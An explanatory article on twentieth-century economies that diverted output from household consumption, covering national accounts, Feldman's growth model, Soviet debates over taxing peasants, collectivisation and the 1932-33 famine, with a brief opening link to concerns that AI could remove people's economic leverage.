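# Economies that grew while holding down household consumption

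## What does it mean to hold down household consumption?

Household consumption is what households spend on goods and services for their own use, such as food, clothes, rent, bus fares and televisions. In most rich economies it accounts for more than half of everything produced. During the twentieth century, several governments directed output away from households and into steel mills, power stations, armies or repaying foreign banks. Some of their economies grew very fast while households received only a little of the growth. Others put enormous effort into fighting a war or repaying a debt and did not grow at all.

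The cases are now relevant to debates about artificial intelligence (AI) because they are the closest historical parallels to an economy in which machines do the work and the output goes to their owners or the state. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that even the worst past systems depended on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs, and that AI could remove this limit.

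### Where factories and weapons go in the accounts

Economists measure output as gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the goods, services and structures that an economy produces in a given period. Much of the older literature on the Soviet Union uses gross national product (GNP), which counts what a country's residents produce, wherever they produce it. The difference hardly matters for an economy as closed as the Soviet one.

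One way to calculate GDP is to add up spending on the final product, buyer by buyer. A textbook unit, CORE Econ's *Aggregate demand and the multiplier model*, gives the sum, which in its common short form is

GDP = C + I + G + (X − M)

Here C is household consumption, I is investment (new equipment and buildings, plus additions to stocks of goods), G is government purchases, and X − M is exports minus imports. The two sides are equal by definition, so for a given level of output, every extra unit of investment, government purchases or net exports leaves one unit less for household consumption.

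A country can use more than it makes for a while by borrowing abroad to import more than it exports. In 2010–19 American households consumed 67.9 per cent of GDP on average, investment took 20.0 and government 14.9, and a trade deficit of 3.1 per cent covered the excess over GDP. Holzman (1955), in *Financing Soviet Economic Development*, found no significant foreign lending among the Soviet Union's sources of finance in the 1930s, so the resources for industrialisation had to come from people at home.

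The category a purchase falls into depends mostly on who buys it. Under the rules in *Fundamental Concepts* (2019), the manual of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, a car is consumption if a family buys it and investment if a business does. New housing is the exception, because it counts as investment even when a family buys it. Only the yearly value of living there counts as consumption, so a building boom lowers the consumption share even if families buy every flat. A factory is investment whoever builds it, though the American accounts list a government's factory under government purchases, while CORE Econ lists it under investment (I).

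A modern "investment share" can include arms, whereas historians of the 1930s and 1940s usually list defence separately. The 1993 edition of the international rules for national accounts treated a tank as a current expense of government, according to UN SIAP, a United Nations training institute for statisticians. The 2008 edition made it a fixed asset, like a lathe. The United Nations text of the 2025 edition keeps warships, military aircraft and tanks in that class and puts most ammunition in inventories. None of these editions counts a tank as household consumption.

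Free schools and clinics are harder to classify, because people benefit from them but they count as government purchases. *Soviet Economic Growth*, a 1988 survey by Ofer, puts Soviet consumption in 1980 at 55 per cent of GNP with these "communal services" and about 50 per cent without them. In Western economies, household consumption without such services was typically 60 to 65 per cent.

Debt repayment shows up in net exports. To pay foreign banks, a country has to earn foreign currency by selling more abroad than it buys. Meat sold abroad, for example, counts as exports (X) and is no longer available for households at home to eat.

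Soviet officials used a different accounting scheme, based on Marx. It divided the net product into consumption and "accumulation" (investment plus additions to stocks and reserves), and it left out services. *The Soviet Economy and Economic Laws* traces the scheme to the second volume of *Capital*. Soviet prices also made investment's share look smaller, because the state taxed consumer goods and subsidised producer goods, meaning machines, steel and other inputs to production. The price of boots included a good deal of tax, while machine tools sold for less than they cost to make. *The Soviet economy* (Davies, Harrison and colleagues, 2018) gives the official figure for investment in 1937 as 11.4 per cent of national income, compared with 25.9 per cent in a Western estimate that removes the taxes and subsidies.

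### A falling share is not a falling level

The consumption share is household consumption as a percentage of output. The consumption level is how much households consume per head, adjusted for price changes. The two can move in opposite directions.

Suppose output doubles from 100 to 200 while the share consumed by households falls from 80 per cent to 50. Household consumption still rises by a quarter, from 80 to 100, but the output left for all other uses grows fivefold, from 20 to 100. Households receive only 20 of the extra 100.

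The arithmetic is a single multiplication:

consumption per head = consumption share × output per head

Consumption per head falls only if its share of output shrinks by a larger factor than output per head grows. In the example, a share of 40 per cent would leave total consumption unchanged, since 40 per cent of 200 is the original 80. Total consumption instead rises to 100, but consumption per head still falls if the population grows by more than a quarter over the same years.

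Soviet history includes a period of each kind. Ofer puts consumption, including communal services, at 73 per cent of GNP in 1928, 64 per cent in 1950 and 55 per cent in 1980. According to Ofer, household consumption per head fell between 1928 and 1940. After 1950, consumption per head rose for almost three decades, enough to transform daily life from a very low starting point, even as consumption's share of GNP fell.

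By a rough calculation, household consumption per head ended that earlier period close to where it began. On the figures in Davies and colleagues, output per head rose by about two-thirds from 1928 to 1939, so consumption per head would have fallen only if the household share of output lost more than about two-fifths of its starting value. Over much the same years, nearly a third of GDP passed from private hands to the state. The private share had started at roughly three-quarters, so it lost slightly more than two-fifths. Because the result is so close, whether consumption appears to have risen or fallen can depend on the choice of prices and sources. Allen (1997) argued in *The Standard of Living in the Soviet Union, 1928-1949* that it rose significantly. Figures per head also don't account for how much people worked. In Ofer's data, household consumption per worker fell substantially.

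### What "suppression" can fairly mean

People call household consumption suppressed in three situations. It may fall. It may grow, but more slowly than output. Or it may be lower than households would choose, given what the economy produces, whether it is rising or falling.

A fall in the level of household consumption does not by itself show that policy caused it, since failed harvests and invasions can also reduce consumption. Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, describes the Soviet economy collapsing under the German attack, and elsewhere estimates that national income fell by 43 per cent between 1940 and 1942. No division of the remaining income could have kept an army in the field and maintained households' old standard of living.

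Consumption that merely grows more slowly than output is even weaker evidence. This happens whenever a country starts to invest more, which people can bring about by choosing to save more. Soviet fixed investment ran at 27 to 29 per cent of GNP from about 1960, compared with a norm of about 20 per cent for advanced economies. But Ofer notes that Japan and Norway invested as much or more over similarly long periods, and Norway did not have a Soviet-style planned economy.

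"Suppression" should mean holding consumption below what households would choose. By this definition, the Soviet Union suppressed consumption between 1950 and 1980, even though household consumption per head grew somewhat faster there than the average for the European members of the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich market economies. At least ten percentage points of GNP that went to consumers in most countries went to investment and defence in the Soviet Union, and Soviet consumers had no say in it.

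Nobody can observe what households would have chosen, but their voluntary saving gives a hint. Holzman found that Soviet households added only a fraction of 1 per cent of their money income to savings deposits each year, while taxes by 1930 took about 50 per cent of household income. This comparison exaggerates how far consumption was held down, because people who have just lost half their income have little left to save, and part of the tax money came back to them as schools, clinics and insurance against sickness and old age. Even so, the gap looks too wide for these two factors to explain fully.

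War complicates the definition because a citizen may sincerely vote for a government that rations butter and still want more than the ration allows. Davies and colleagues observe that the British and American war economies shared many features with the Soviet one, but that British and American leaders still answered to the law and to public opinion. People in wartime Britain consumed less than they would otherwise have bought, but many of them would probably have agreed to consume that little.

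### How governments move output away from households

The methods are few, and most governments have combined several:

- **Taxes** take income directly or raise the price of what people buy; in the Soviet Union taxes on commodities, mostly hidden in shop prices, brought in two-thirds to three-quarters of the state's budget revenue, by Holzman's reckoning.
- **Compulsory deliveries**, or procurement, oblige farmers to hand over produce at prices the state sets, an arrangement that Temin (1991), in *Soviet and Nazi Economic Planning in the 1930s*, finds in both countries.
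- **Low wages** leave the employer, often the state itself, with more of the value that workers produce.
- **Rationing** caps what a household may buy however much money it has, and the money left over becomes forced saving, income that people cannot spend.
- **Inflation** lets a government pay with newly created money while prices run ahead of wages, so that the same pay packet buys less.
- **Low interest on savings** passes cheap credit to the state or its favoured firms at the depositors' expense.

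Some of these methods are much easier to see than others, and governments have reasons to prefer the less visible ones. Holzman thought Soviet planners relied on commodity taxes partly because workers notice a cut in take-home pay more than a rise in prices. A heavy income tax would also have narrowed the wage differences that drew people into skilled or unpleasant jobs. For about twenty years, Soviet economists avoided calling the main commodity tax a tax on the population and instead called it "accumulation of socialized industry".

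### The cases

| Case | Dates | Where the output went | Did the economy grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet industrialisation | 1928–40 | Heavy industry, then increasingly arms | Yes, very unevenly |
| Nazi Germany | 1933–45 | Rearmament, then war | Yes, until the collapse of 1944–45 |
| Britain and the United States at war | 1939–45 | Arms and armed forces | Yes, above all the United States |
| Soviet Union at war | 1941–45 | Arms and armed forces | No: a steep fall, then partial recovery |
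| Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | 1950s–80s | Investment, much of it in export industries | Yes, very fast |
| China | Since the 1990s | Factories, housing, infrastructure | Yes, very fast |
| Romania | 1980s | Repayment of foreign debt | Little or not at all |
| North Korea | 1990s | The army and the state | No: it shrank, with famine |

The economies differ in how much output they diverted from household consumption and in how they used it. Even in peacetime, Chinese households consumed only 37 per cent of GDP in 2010–19, according to CORE Econ.

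An economy can mobilise its labour and capital without growing much. Davies and colleagues describe the Soviet first five-year plan as industrialisation without growth. Large amounts of labour and capital went into industry, and famine in the countryside killed up to six million people, yet output per head in 1932 was only 3 or 4 per cent higher than in 1928. Nearly all the decade's gain in output per head came in the next five years. Countries that mobilised for the Second World War also differed in how much they grew. American real GDP rose by 72 per cent between 1940 and 1945, according to CEPR's essay collection *The Economics of the Second World War*. The Soviet Union also mobilised its economy for the war, but its output fell sharply in the first two years.

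Romania in the 1980s and North Korea in the 1990s show how far rulers can hold down household consumption, though neither country was a growth success. Nicolae Ceaușescu's government in Romania exported food and fuel to pay off its foreign debt while people queued for bread and lived in unheated flats, and a revolution overthrew him in December 1989. North Korea's government kept up one of the largest armies in the world through a famine that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people, and it is still in power.

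## Can production keep growing if it is not aimed at consumers?

Karl Marx divided the economy into two "departments". Department I makes means of production, such as coal, steel and machines, and Department II makes consumer goods. In the second volume of *Capital*, he drew up tables showing how much each department must sell to the other for output to grow every year with nothing left unsold.

Around 1900, Marx's readers disagreed about what these tables implied. Many socialists expected capitalism to fall into crisis because badly paid workers could never buy everything the factories made. Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, an economist in the Russian Empire, used the same tables to argue that factories did not need workers as customers.

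### Machines as customers

Tugan-Baranovsky concluded that total demand does not have to fall, however little people consume, as long as the branches of industry grow in the right proportions to each other. Suppose a factory owner replaces some workers with a machine. The dismissed workers buy less bread, so demand for consumer goods falls. But somebody has to build, fuel and oil the machine, so demand for producer goods rises. The same thing happens when an owner spends his profits on equipment instead of luxuries.

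He then considered an extreme case in which machines replaced every worker except one. That worker could "keep the entire colossus of machines in motion", making both new machines and consumer goods for the capitalists. If the capitalists chose to consume less, more coal and iron would go into producing coal and iron, and this would continue until the deposits ran out.

The Bolshevik theorist Bukharin (1925) quoted this passage in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital* to attack it. He argued that machines are always built to make particular things. If the coal and iron end up in textile mills and breweries, more machines eventually produce more cloth and beer, and the economy collapses if nobody can buy them. If the coal and iron serve only to produce more coal and iron, the work has no connection with human needs, and in Bukharin's view the capitalists might as well order their one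 remaining worker to spit at the ceiling all day.

Bukharin was right that Tugan-Baranovsky never asked what the new machines were for. But even if it is pointless to produce coal and iron only to make more coal and iron, it does not follow that production would stop. Bukharin also did not consider a third use for the metal, which is weapons. Weapons are neither consumer goods nor means of production, but a government that wants an army has a reason to keep making them.

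Luxemburg, in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), objected that Tugan-Baranovsky had copied Marx's tables with different figures and treated sums that worked on paper as evidence about real economies. She wrote that such growth could go on until the ink and paper ran out. She also quoted the Marxist writer Karl Kautsky on why heavy industry was outgrowing consumer industry. A peasant family once grew the flax for a shirt and made the linen itself, whereas a modern shirt takes hundreds of enterprises, including those that make the rails and steam engines to carry the cotton. Most of these enterprises make producer goods, but the end product is still a shirt. A country that exports machinery can also seem to need no consumers because its consumers live abroad.

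Luxemburg's objection works well against Tugan-Baranovsky's picture of capitalism. The Polish economist Michał Kalecki made a related point in 1967, quoted in *Short Note on the Supermultiplier*, that capitalists do not decide on investment together, so nothing ensures that they will invest enough to make the scheme work. A planning office can decide for the whole economy, as Tugan-Baranovsky himself had seen. He wrote that if planners knew what every branch needed and could move labour and capital freely, supply would not exceed demand "however low the level of social consumption".

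Whether production can keep growing without being aimed at consumers is a different question from whether that growth serves anyone. Arithmetic can answer much of the first question, which is about proportions between industries, but the second depends on who wants the output. Bukharin and Luxemburg both expected the share of work devoted to producer goods to grow even faster under socialism than under capitalism, but they assumed that the people would eventually benefit.

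### Feldman's model

Grigory Feldman (also spelled Fel'dman), an electrical engineer at Gosplan, the Soviet state planning commission, worked out the arithmetic. He considered Marx's tables "applicable to any social formation" (Spulber 1964, *Foundations of Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth*), but thought they needed changes before planners could use them. Ellman (2018) writes in *Fel'dman, Grigorii* that Feldman is widely regarded as the father of the "heavy industry first" strategy.

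In *National Income and Its Growth* (1928), Feldman said he wanted to find out how much the mass of the population could consume and how fast that amount could grow. He redrew the line between Marx's departments for this purpose. His consumer-goods sector includes everything needed to keep consumption at its present level, including the cotton fields and spinning mills that maintain the existing supply of cloth. His producer-goods sector includes only what adds to the economy's capacity.

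The model was forgotten after the early 1930s. Evsey Domar, an American economist who had grown up in a Russian-speaking city in Manchuria, restated it much more clearly in 1957.

Let I be the yearly output of producer goods, which is also total investment because these goods can't be consumed. Let C be the yearly output of consumer goods. A fraction g of new producer goods goes back into the producer-goods sector, and the rest, 1 − g, goes to the consumer-goods sector. V is the capital needed per unit of yearly output, which for simplicity is the same in both sectors. If V is 4, a factory worth 400 produces goods worth 100 a year.

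The producer-goods sector receives new capital of gI each year. Dividing by V gives the extra output:

dI/dt = gI/V, so I = I₀e^(gt/V)

Investment therefore grows at the rate g/V. The consumer-goods sector receives (1 − g)I, so its output rises by

dC/dt = (1 − g)I/V

Substituting the expression for I and adding up the gains from the start to year t gives

C = C₀ + I₀((1 − g)/g)(e^(gt/V) − 1)

After enough years, the starting values hardly matter. C approaches (1 − g)/g times I, and the consumption share, C/(C + I), approaches 1 − g. If a planner keeps sending half of all investment to heavy industry (g = 0.5), household consumption approaches half of output.

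### Four ways to divide the machines

The table shows how much people consume under different choices of g in an economy that makes 80 units of consumer goods and 20 of producer goods a year. V is 4, and growth compounds continuously. The table includes g = 0.8 to show how the wait lengthens.

| | g = 0.2 | g = 0.5 | g = 0.8 | g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption at the start | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
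| After 5 years | 103 | 97 | 89 | 80 |
| After 10 years | 132 | 130 | 112 | 80 |
| After 20 years | 217 | 304 | 348 | 80 |
| After 30 years | 359 | 910 | 2,092 | 80 |
| Growth of investment per year | 5% | 12.5% | 20% | 25% |
| Consumption share in the long run | 80% | 50% | 20% | 0% |

With g = 0.2, everything grows at 5 per cent and the consumption share stays at 80 per cent. The producer-goods sector already has a fifth of the capital (80 out of 400), so giving it a fifth of the new capital keeps both sectors growing at the same rate. Feldman showed that steady growth always requires the sector's share of new capital to equal its share of existing capital.

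With g = 0.5, consumption at first rises by only 2.5 a year, compared with 4 under the balanced plan. It stays below the balanced path for almost 11 years, though never by much more than 5 per cent, and then rises above it. Total consumption since the start catches up after about 15 years. With g = 0.8, consumption takes over 14 years to overtake the balanced path.

Consumption doesn't fall in any of the columns, because the looms and bakeries that exist at the start go on producing and heavy industry takes only new machines. On these assumptions, industrialising quickly makes consumption grow more slowly. Consumption per head could still fall if the population grew faster than consumption, but the model by itself doesn't explain a famine. Allen later built a simulation of Soviet growth on Feldman's model.

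When g = 1, every new machine goes into making more machines. Consumption stays at 80 permanently while investment grows at 25 per cent a year. After 20 years investment is almost 3,000 and households receive less than 3 per cent of output. This is Tugan-Baranovsky's coal and iron argument in algebraic form, and the arithmetic works. In the second part of his study, *The Interdependence of the Rates of Growth* (1928), Feldman identified this rate, 1/V in Domar's notation, as the fastest at which the producer-goods sector can grow. He noted that at this rate the capital that makes consumer goods stops growing.

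Feldman accepted "production for its own sake" in a socialist economy only as a temporary measure to prepare for faster growth of consumption. In the example, if the planners set g at 1 for ten years and then switch to 0.2, consumption reaches 183 in year 12, compared with 146 under the balanced plan.

But the same calculation can also justify putting off the switch. At the end of the ten years, an eleventh year of building machines would allow even more consumption later, and so would a twelfth. The equations don't set a date for the switch, and if the planners postpone it every year, households never receive the extra consumption.

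### What Feldman recommended

Feldman first recommended getting more out of existing equipment, for instance by running factories for several shifts a day. Spulber describes him urging policymakers to do this until the country was industrialised enough to shift the balance of capital. Feldman also found that enlarging the producer-goods sector brought diminishing gains, and did little for growth once that sector was about one to two times the size of the consumer-goods sector.

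A year later, in *The Analytical Method of Constructing Perspective Plans* (1929), Feldman applied his method to the first five-year plan, which aimed to raise the growth of national income from 7.5 per cent a year to about 17. Each unit of Soviet capital then produced about 0.45 units of output a year. At that rate, steady growth of 17 per cent requires new investment of about 38 per cent of national income. If better use of equipment raised output to 0.75 units, about 23 per cent would be enough. Feldman concluded that the country could then meet the target and keep consumption high throughout.

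The plan as adopted relied much more on accumulation. Feldman calculated that accumulation would rise from 23.8 per cent of consumption in 1928 to 43.5 per cent a year later and 72.0 per cent by the end of the plan. Consumption would therefore fall from about 81 per cent of national income to 58 per cent. Feldman was struck by how sharply the growth of consumption slowed in 1929. Even so, he expected consumption over the whole plan to grow many times faster than it ever had in any country, and his method did not predict the famine.

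### What has to hold for the model to work

The result depends on four simplifications, and dropping any of them changes what happens to households:

- Capital cannot move between the sectors. Nobody, in Feldman's example, can build a rolling mill with a weaving loom. If factories could change over easily, consumption could rise as soon as the planners wanted, with no long wait. It could also fall at once, because a ruler could turn a tractor plant over to tanks or a clothing factory over to uniforms.
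- Labour is plentiful. Feldman argued that millions of Soviet workers had no equipment beyond work gloves and shovels, so capital was the real shortage. Once a country runs out of spare workers, new machines stand idle unless each worker can run more of them, and growth slows to the pace of the workforce and its productivity.
- There is no foreign trade. A country that trades can sell grain and buy machines, which speeds up investment without waiting for its own machine industry to grow. But this also lets a government turn today's food into tomorrow's steel mills, so consumption can fall below its starting level.
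- Capital does not wear out. Suppose 5 per cent of it does each year. In the example, replacing worn-out equipment would use up the entire 20 of investment, and the balanced plan would produce no growth. With g = 1, consumption would no longer stay at 80 but halve about every 14 years, as the looms and bakeries fell apart. (Feldman sidestepped this by counting ordinary replacement in the consumer-goods sector as part of that sector's own work.)

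V also has to stay constant. If each extra machine adds less output than the last, as economists usually assume, investment can raise consumption only up to a limit, which economists call the golden rule. Feldman's own figures suggested such diminishing returns. The yield on industrial capital was rising before the five-year plan, but the plan's figures implied that it would fall as fixed capital accumulated.

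Consumer demand is also passive in the model. Whatever the consumer-goods sector makes counts as consumption, even boots in the wrong sizes. *Structural Change and Decisions on Investment Allocation* (Araujo and Teixeira, 2002) extended the model to many sectors in which demand changes at different rates.

India used a similar model and ran into trouble over foreign trade. The statistician Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis developed it independently in 1953, and the HET Website, a reference site on the history of economic thought, describes the two models as formally equivalent. His work guided India's second five-year plan, which began in 1956 and favoured heavy industry. The country's foreign-currency reserves soon ran down, and in 1958 the government had to revise the plan.

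### When workers have to eat

In the 1960s, Domar raised a deeper problem with the assumption of plentiful labour. Even if recruits are unlimited, somebody has to feed, clothe and house them. When g = 1, the producer-goods sector grows almost 150-fold in 20 years. If it needs workers in proportion to its machines, they and everyone else have to live on the original 80 of consumer goods. Feldman had already written that more capital in the producer-goods sector means more consumption there, unless productivity rises, wages fall or some of the new capital stays in reserve, but his main equations leave this out. Tugan-Baranovsky avoided the problem by supposing that one worker could run everything.

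In a paper published in German in 1937, the mathematician John von Neumann modelled an economy as a list of processes, each of which uses up some goods at the start of a period and delivers others at the end. The goods used up include whatever the workers need to live on, so feeding a miner is the same kind of operation as fuelling a furnace. In the model, everything left over after these necessities goes back into production.

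If process i runs at scale xᵢ, uses up aᵢⱼ of good j and delivers bᵢⱼ of it, the economy can grow by a factor α each period only if, for every good j,

Σ xᵢbᵢⱼ ≥ α Σ xᵢaᵢⱼ

This period's output of each good must cover next period's larger requirement. Von Neumann proved that some mix of processes makes α as large as possible, and that at suitable prices the growth rate equals the interest rate. Nobody in this economy chooses what to consume. People's consumption appears only in the aᵢⱼ, as an input to production.

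A small example shows how the need to feed workers slows growth. Suppose each machine in the machine industry makes a quarter of a new machine a year, and nothing wears out. If machines needed no crews, all of them could make machines, and their number would grow by 25 per cent a year. Now suppose every machine needs a crew whose yearly food equals a sixth of what one machine can produce in farming. A fifth of the machines then have to produce food, and growth drops to 20 per cent.

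A ruler who cares only about growth might halve the ration. If the crews work as well as before, growth rises to about 22.4 per cent. But if hungry crews get a tenth less out of every machine, on the farms as well as in the factories, growth falls back to 20 per cent, the rate before the cut. If they produce any less than that, the cut slows growth. The consumption floor is the level below which further cuts reduce growth. In this example the floor comes from lost work alone, without counting the risk of revolt.

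## How did the Soviet state take resources from peasants to build industry?

Feldman's model includes machines and consumer goods but no farms. *The Economics of Price Scissors* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1983) points out that models of this kind implicitly assume a government can make the countryside deliver all the food the towns need, however little it gets in return. In the 1920s the Soviet government could not do this. Peasants had taken over the landlords' estates during the revolution, and small farms made up more than 98 per cent of the sown land. The state owned large-scale industry, banking and foreign trade (Harrison, 1985, *Primary Accumulation in the Soviet Transition*), but it had to buy grain from peasants, who could choose not to sell.

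The Bolsheviks had already tried seizing grain during the civil war, and it had failed. By 1921 peasants were sowing about 35 per cent less land than in 1916, according to *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024). The requisitions and the fighting contributed to a famine that killed around five million people. Lenin then introduced the New Economic Policy (NEP), which let peasants sell what they had left after tax. By 1926 total farm output had returned to its 1913 level, and peasants were eating better because they kept more of what they grew.

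### Preobrazhensky against Bukharin

Evgeny Preobrazhensky, the leading economist of Trotsky's left opposition, thought state industry was too small to pay for its own growth. Marx had used the term "primitive accumulation" for the violent process that drove English peasants off the land before industrial capitalism began. Preobrazhensky argued that a poor socialist country needed a "primitive socialist accumulation", in which the state takes resources from outside the state sector, above all from peasants. The state should "take more, not less, from the small-scale producers than capitalism took", he wrote in a text translated in *Foundations of Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth*. He expected the state to take this larger amount out of the higher incomes that industrialisation would bring these producers.

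Preobrazhensky listed many ways to do this, including taxes, rail freight rates, bank credit, trading margins and printing money. He preferred to use prices, because the state had a near-monopoly of factory goods and could charge more for them. Sah and Stiglitz cite his reasons in their 1986 reply to critics, *The Economics of Price Scissors*. Raising prices didn't require paying tax collectors, and he considered direct taxation "the most dangerous way, leading to a break with the peasants".

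Bukharin wanted the opposite policy, which was to sell consumer goods to peasants cheaply, pay them more for grain and build up light industry first. He expected that as peasants grew richer, they would sow more, sell more and buy more cloth, and the country would slowly save enough for heavy industry. He called this "riding into socialism on a peasant nag" (Goldman 2022, *Blood on the Red Banner*). He warned that if the state squeezed peasants, they would withdraw from the market, and the state would then have to use force.

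Both men could point to the "scissors crisis" of 1923. Industry had worn-out machinery and high costs, so factory goods became very expensive relative to food. On a graph, rising industrial prices and falling farm prices looked like an open pair of scissors. Peasants had less reason to sell food, and after workers' unrest the government cut the prices of consumer goods to encourage peasants to sell again. This eased the crisis but did nothing about the shortage of goods. Making more goods required investment, which depended on exporting grain, and peasants would not sell more grain until there were more goods to buy.

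### How grain becomes a steel mill

The Soviet state could use prices to raise money for investment. In a made-up example, a village sells the state 100 tonnes of grain for 5,000 roubles. Milling, baking and transport cost 3,000, and the bread sells in the city for 20,000. The state takes the remaining 12,000 as turnover tax, the main Soviet tax on commodities. The villagers then spend their 5,000 roubles on cloth that cost 2,500 to make, so the state collects another 2,500.

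The state uses its 14,500 roubles to pay people to build a steel mill. Suppose all the costs are wages and everyone in the city spends their pay on this bread:

| Who eats the bread | Pay in roubles | Share of the bread |
|---|---|---|
| Millers, bakers and carters | 3,000 | 15% |
| Cloth workers | 2,500 | 12.5% |
| Builders of the steel mill | 14,500 | 72.5% |

Nearly three-quarters of the village's grain therefore feeds people who make nothing for the village. If the bread still sold for 20,000 roubles but the state took no tax, the villagers would earn 17,000 and could buy almost seven times as much cloth. The builders would have to weave that cloth instead of building. Exporting the grain to pay for machinery has the same effect on the village.

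### Who pays when grain is cheap

In this example, city workers also pay the high bread price. Preobrazhensky believed the state could take resources from peasants without hurting industrial workers. Sah and Stiglitz tested this with a model of a country that cannot freely import food, in which peasants choose how much to sell.

The state's surplus in the model is

I = N(Y − w)

where N is the number of industrial workers, Y is what each produces and w is the wage, both measured in industrial goods. The grain price does not appear, so making grain cheaper raises the surplus only if wages fall. And wages have to fall. When the price drops, peasants sell less grain while workers want to eat more of it, and the only way to make demand match supply is to cut workers' pay.

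Suppose that when the grain price falls by 1 per cent, peasants sell 0.5 per cent less and workers want 0.6 per cent more, and that when wages fall by 1 per cent, workers buy 0.8 per cent less food. To keep demand in line with supply, the state must then cut wages by (0.5 + 0.6)/0.8, or about 1.4 per cent, for each 1 per cent it cuts from the grain price. A 10 per cent cut in the grain price therefore requires a wage cut of about 14 per cent. Workers who spend half their pay on food gain about 5 per cent from the cheaper grain, so they end up about 9 per cent worse off.

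Preobrazhensky was therefore right that squeezing peasants raises accumulation, but wrong that workers could escape the burden. The state gains more when peasants reduce their grain sales more sharply, because this forces a bigger cut in workers' pay, which is the source of the surplus.

The result depends on the assumption that the country cannot trade freely. With free trade, the state could set grain prices and wages separately, and squeezing peasants beyond a certain point would reduce the surplus. Sah and Stiglitz defend this assumption by citing 1923, when Soviet imports were under 11 per cent of their 1913 volume and exports under 15 per cent. The model also assumes that peasants are free not to sell, which stopped being true at the end of the 1920s.

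### The procurement crisis of 1927–28

In 1927 the party expelled Trotsky, Preobrazhensky and thousands of their supporters, and Bukharin's side seemed to have won. But the harvest that year was smaller than the previous one, and the state's agencies bought only half as much grain. Riots and protests broke out in the towns.

Harrison argues that peasants held back grain because there was little to buy. The state's investment programme was putting money into people's hands faster than factories could make consumer goods, so a peasant who sold grain got banknotes he couldn't spend. Better-off peasants could also wait for the higher prices of spring. The price scissors, the gap between industrial and farm prices, are an unlikely cause because they were closing. In Harrison's figures, industrial prices relative to farm prices were 56 per cent above their 1913 level in 1925/26, 37 per cent above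 in 1927/28 and 28 per cent above in 1928/29.

The Soviet government pushed down the price of grain. Stalin ruled out cutting investment, and letting the prices of factory goods rise until demand matched supply would have made the fall in living standards obvious. Farmers responded to the low grain price by switching to livestock, dairy and vegetables, whose prices the state controlled less tightly, and the grain shortage got worse.

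Party officials began confiscating grain from peasants they accused of hoarding. In July 1928 Stalin told the party's Central Committee that peasants would have to accept less for their grain and "overpay" for manufactured goods. He called this a "tribute" and said it was necessary because the Soviet Union, unlike Britain, had no colonies to plunder. The policy was essentially Preobrazhensky's, and Goldman notes that Stalin, like Preobrazhensky, still expected to carry it out through prices and taxes. Bukharin called Stalin's grain seizures "military-feudal exploitation". Preobrazhensky proposed that the expelled oppositionists return to the party and help with industrialisation, but Stalin's government executed him in 1937.

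### Collectivisation as a way to take grain

From late 1929 the party forced peasant households to merge their farms into large collective ones, which had to deliver set quantities of grain at the state's price. Peasants who owned their grain could respond to a low price by feeding the grain to their pigs instead of selling it, and collectivisation largely removed that option. By the summer of 1932 more than 60 per cent of rural households belonged to collective farms.

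The state could now pay very little. Between 1928 and 1932 it raised the price it paid for planned deliveries by 9 per cent, while state and co-operative shops in the villages almost tripled their prices for manufactured goods. The payment for the same delivery therefore bought only a little over a third as much in those shops as it had in 1928.

Peasants slaughtered and ate their animals before the collective farms could take them, or neglected them afterwards. Between 1929 and 1932, the number of horses fell by 42 per cent and the number of cattle by 40 per cent. Because horses pulled the ploughs and manure fertilised the soil, these losses cut later harvests. They also made a bad harvest more dangerous, because families had fewer animals they could eat to survive.

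The state also deported between 1.7 and 2 million people as "kulaks", meaning rich peasants, to Siberia and other remote regions. Many had simply resisted or been singled out by local activists, and many were among the better farmers. Those who stayed could be executed for petty theft from collective farm stocks. If a village missed its quotas, the state could seize its other food and cut off its supplies of manufactured goods. In 1932 the government introduced internal passports for townspeople but not for peasants, who could not legally move to a town without one.

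Gregory and Harrison (2004), in *Accumulation and Labor Coercion Under Late Stalinism*, observe that Stalin focused on what he could control, the sown area and the state's share of the crop, but could not control the harvest. The estimates of Markevich and colleagues for Ukraine make the problem plain. Published harvest figures were inflated, so they worked backwards from the state's share as recorded in a secret planning report:

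| Ukraine, million tonnes of grain | 1930 | 1931 | 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 23.2 | 16.8 | 9.1 |
| Taken by the state | 7.7 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Left in the countryside | 15.5 | 9.5 | 4.9 |
| State's share | 33% | 43% | 46% |

The state took less grain in 1932 than in 1930, but the harvest had fallen much further. The earlier deliveries had caused part of that fall by leaving peasants so hungry that they ate their seed grain.

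### The famine of 1932–33

After the state took its share of the 1932 harvest, rural Ukraine had about 0.5 kg of grain per person per day, including seed. By Soviet guidelines, people needed about 0.78 kg. If the state had taken nothing, the countryside would have had 1.01 kg. If it had taken only enough to feed Ukraine's own towns, everyone in Ukraine would have had about 0.79 kg. The other republics grew about 1 kg per person per day, so they did not need Ukrainian grain to avoid starving.

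Deaths peaked in early 1933. That January, Moscow closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus to stop peasants leaving in search of food. Aid to Ukraine in 1932 came to about 15 grams per person per day.

Estimates of the famine's death toll across the Soviet Union range from 5 to 10.8 million, and researchers most often cite seven million. Estimates for Ukraine range from 2.6 to 3.9 million, and those for Kazakhstan from 1 to 1.5 million. If the total was seven million, the famine killed 82 to 122 of every 1,000 people in Ukraine and 15 to 32 of every 1,000 in Russia.

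Historians have argued for decades about why Ukraine suffered so much more. Some think Stalin used hunger as a weapon against Ukrainians, though nobody has found an order from him to starve Ukraine. Others, including R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft, blame bad weather and a failed harvest in a region from which the state took a lot of grain, and see no special policy against Ukrainians.

Markevich and colleagues approached the question statistically, using data on 19 provinces of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. In simplified form, they estimated

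deaths per 1,000 = β(Ukrainian share × famine) + γ(grain per head × famine) + other factors

where "famine" equals 1 for the famine year and 0 otherwise. If poor harvests explained the deaths, γ should be negative, with more people dying where less grain grew. They found no such pattern, but β was large. Between two provinces with similar growing conditions and equally large towns, one populated entirely by Ukrainians would have had 51 more deaths per 1,000 than one with no Ukrainians.

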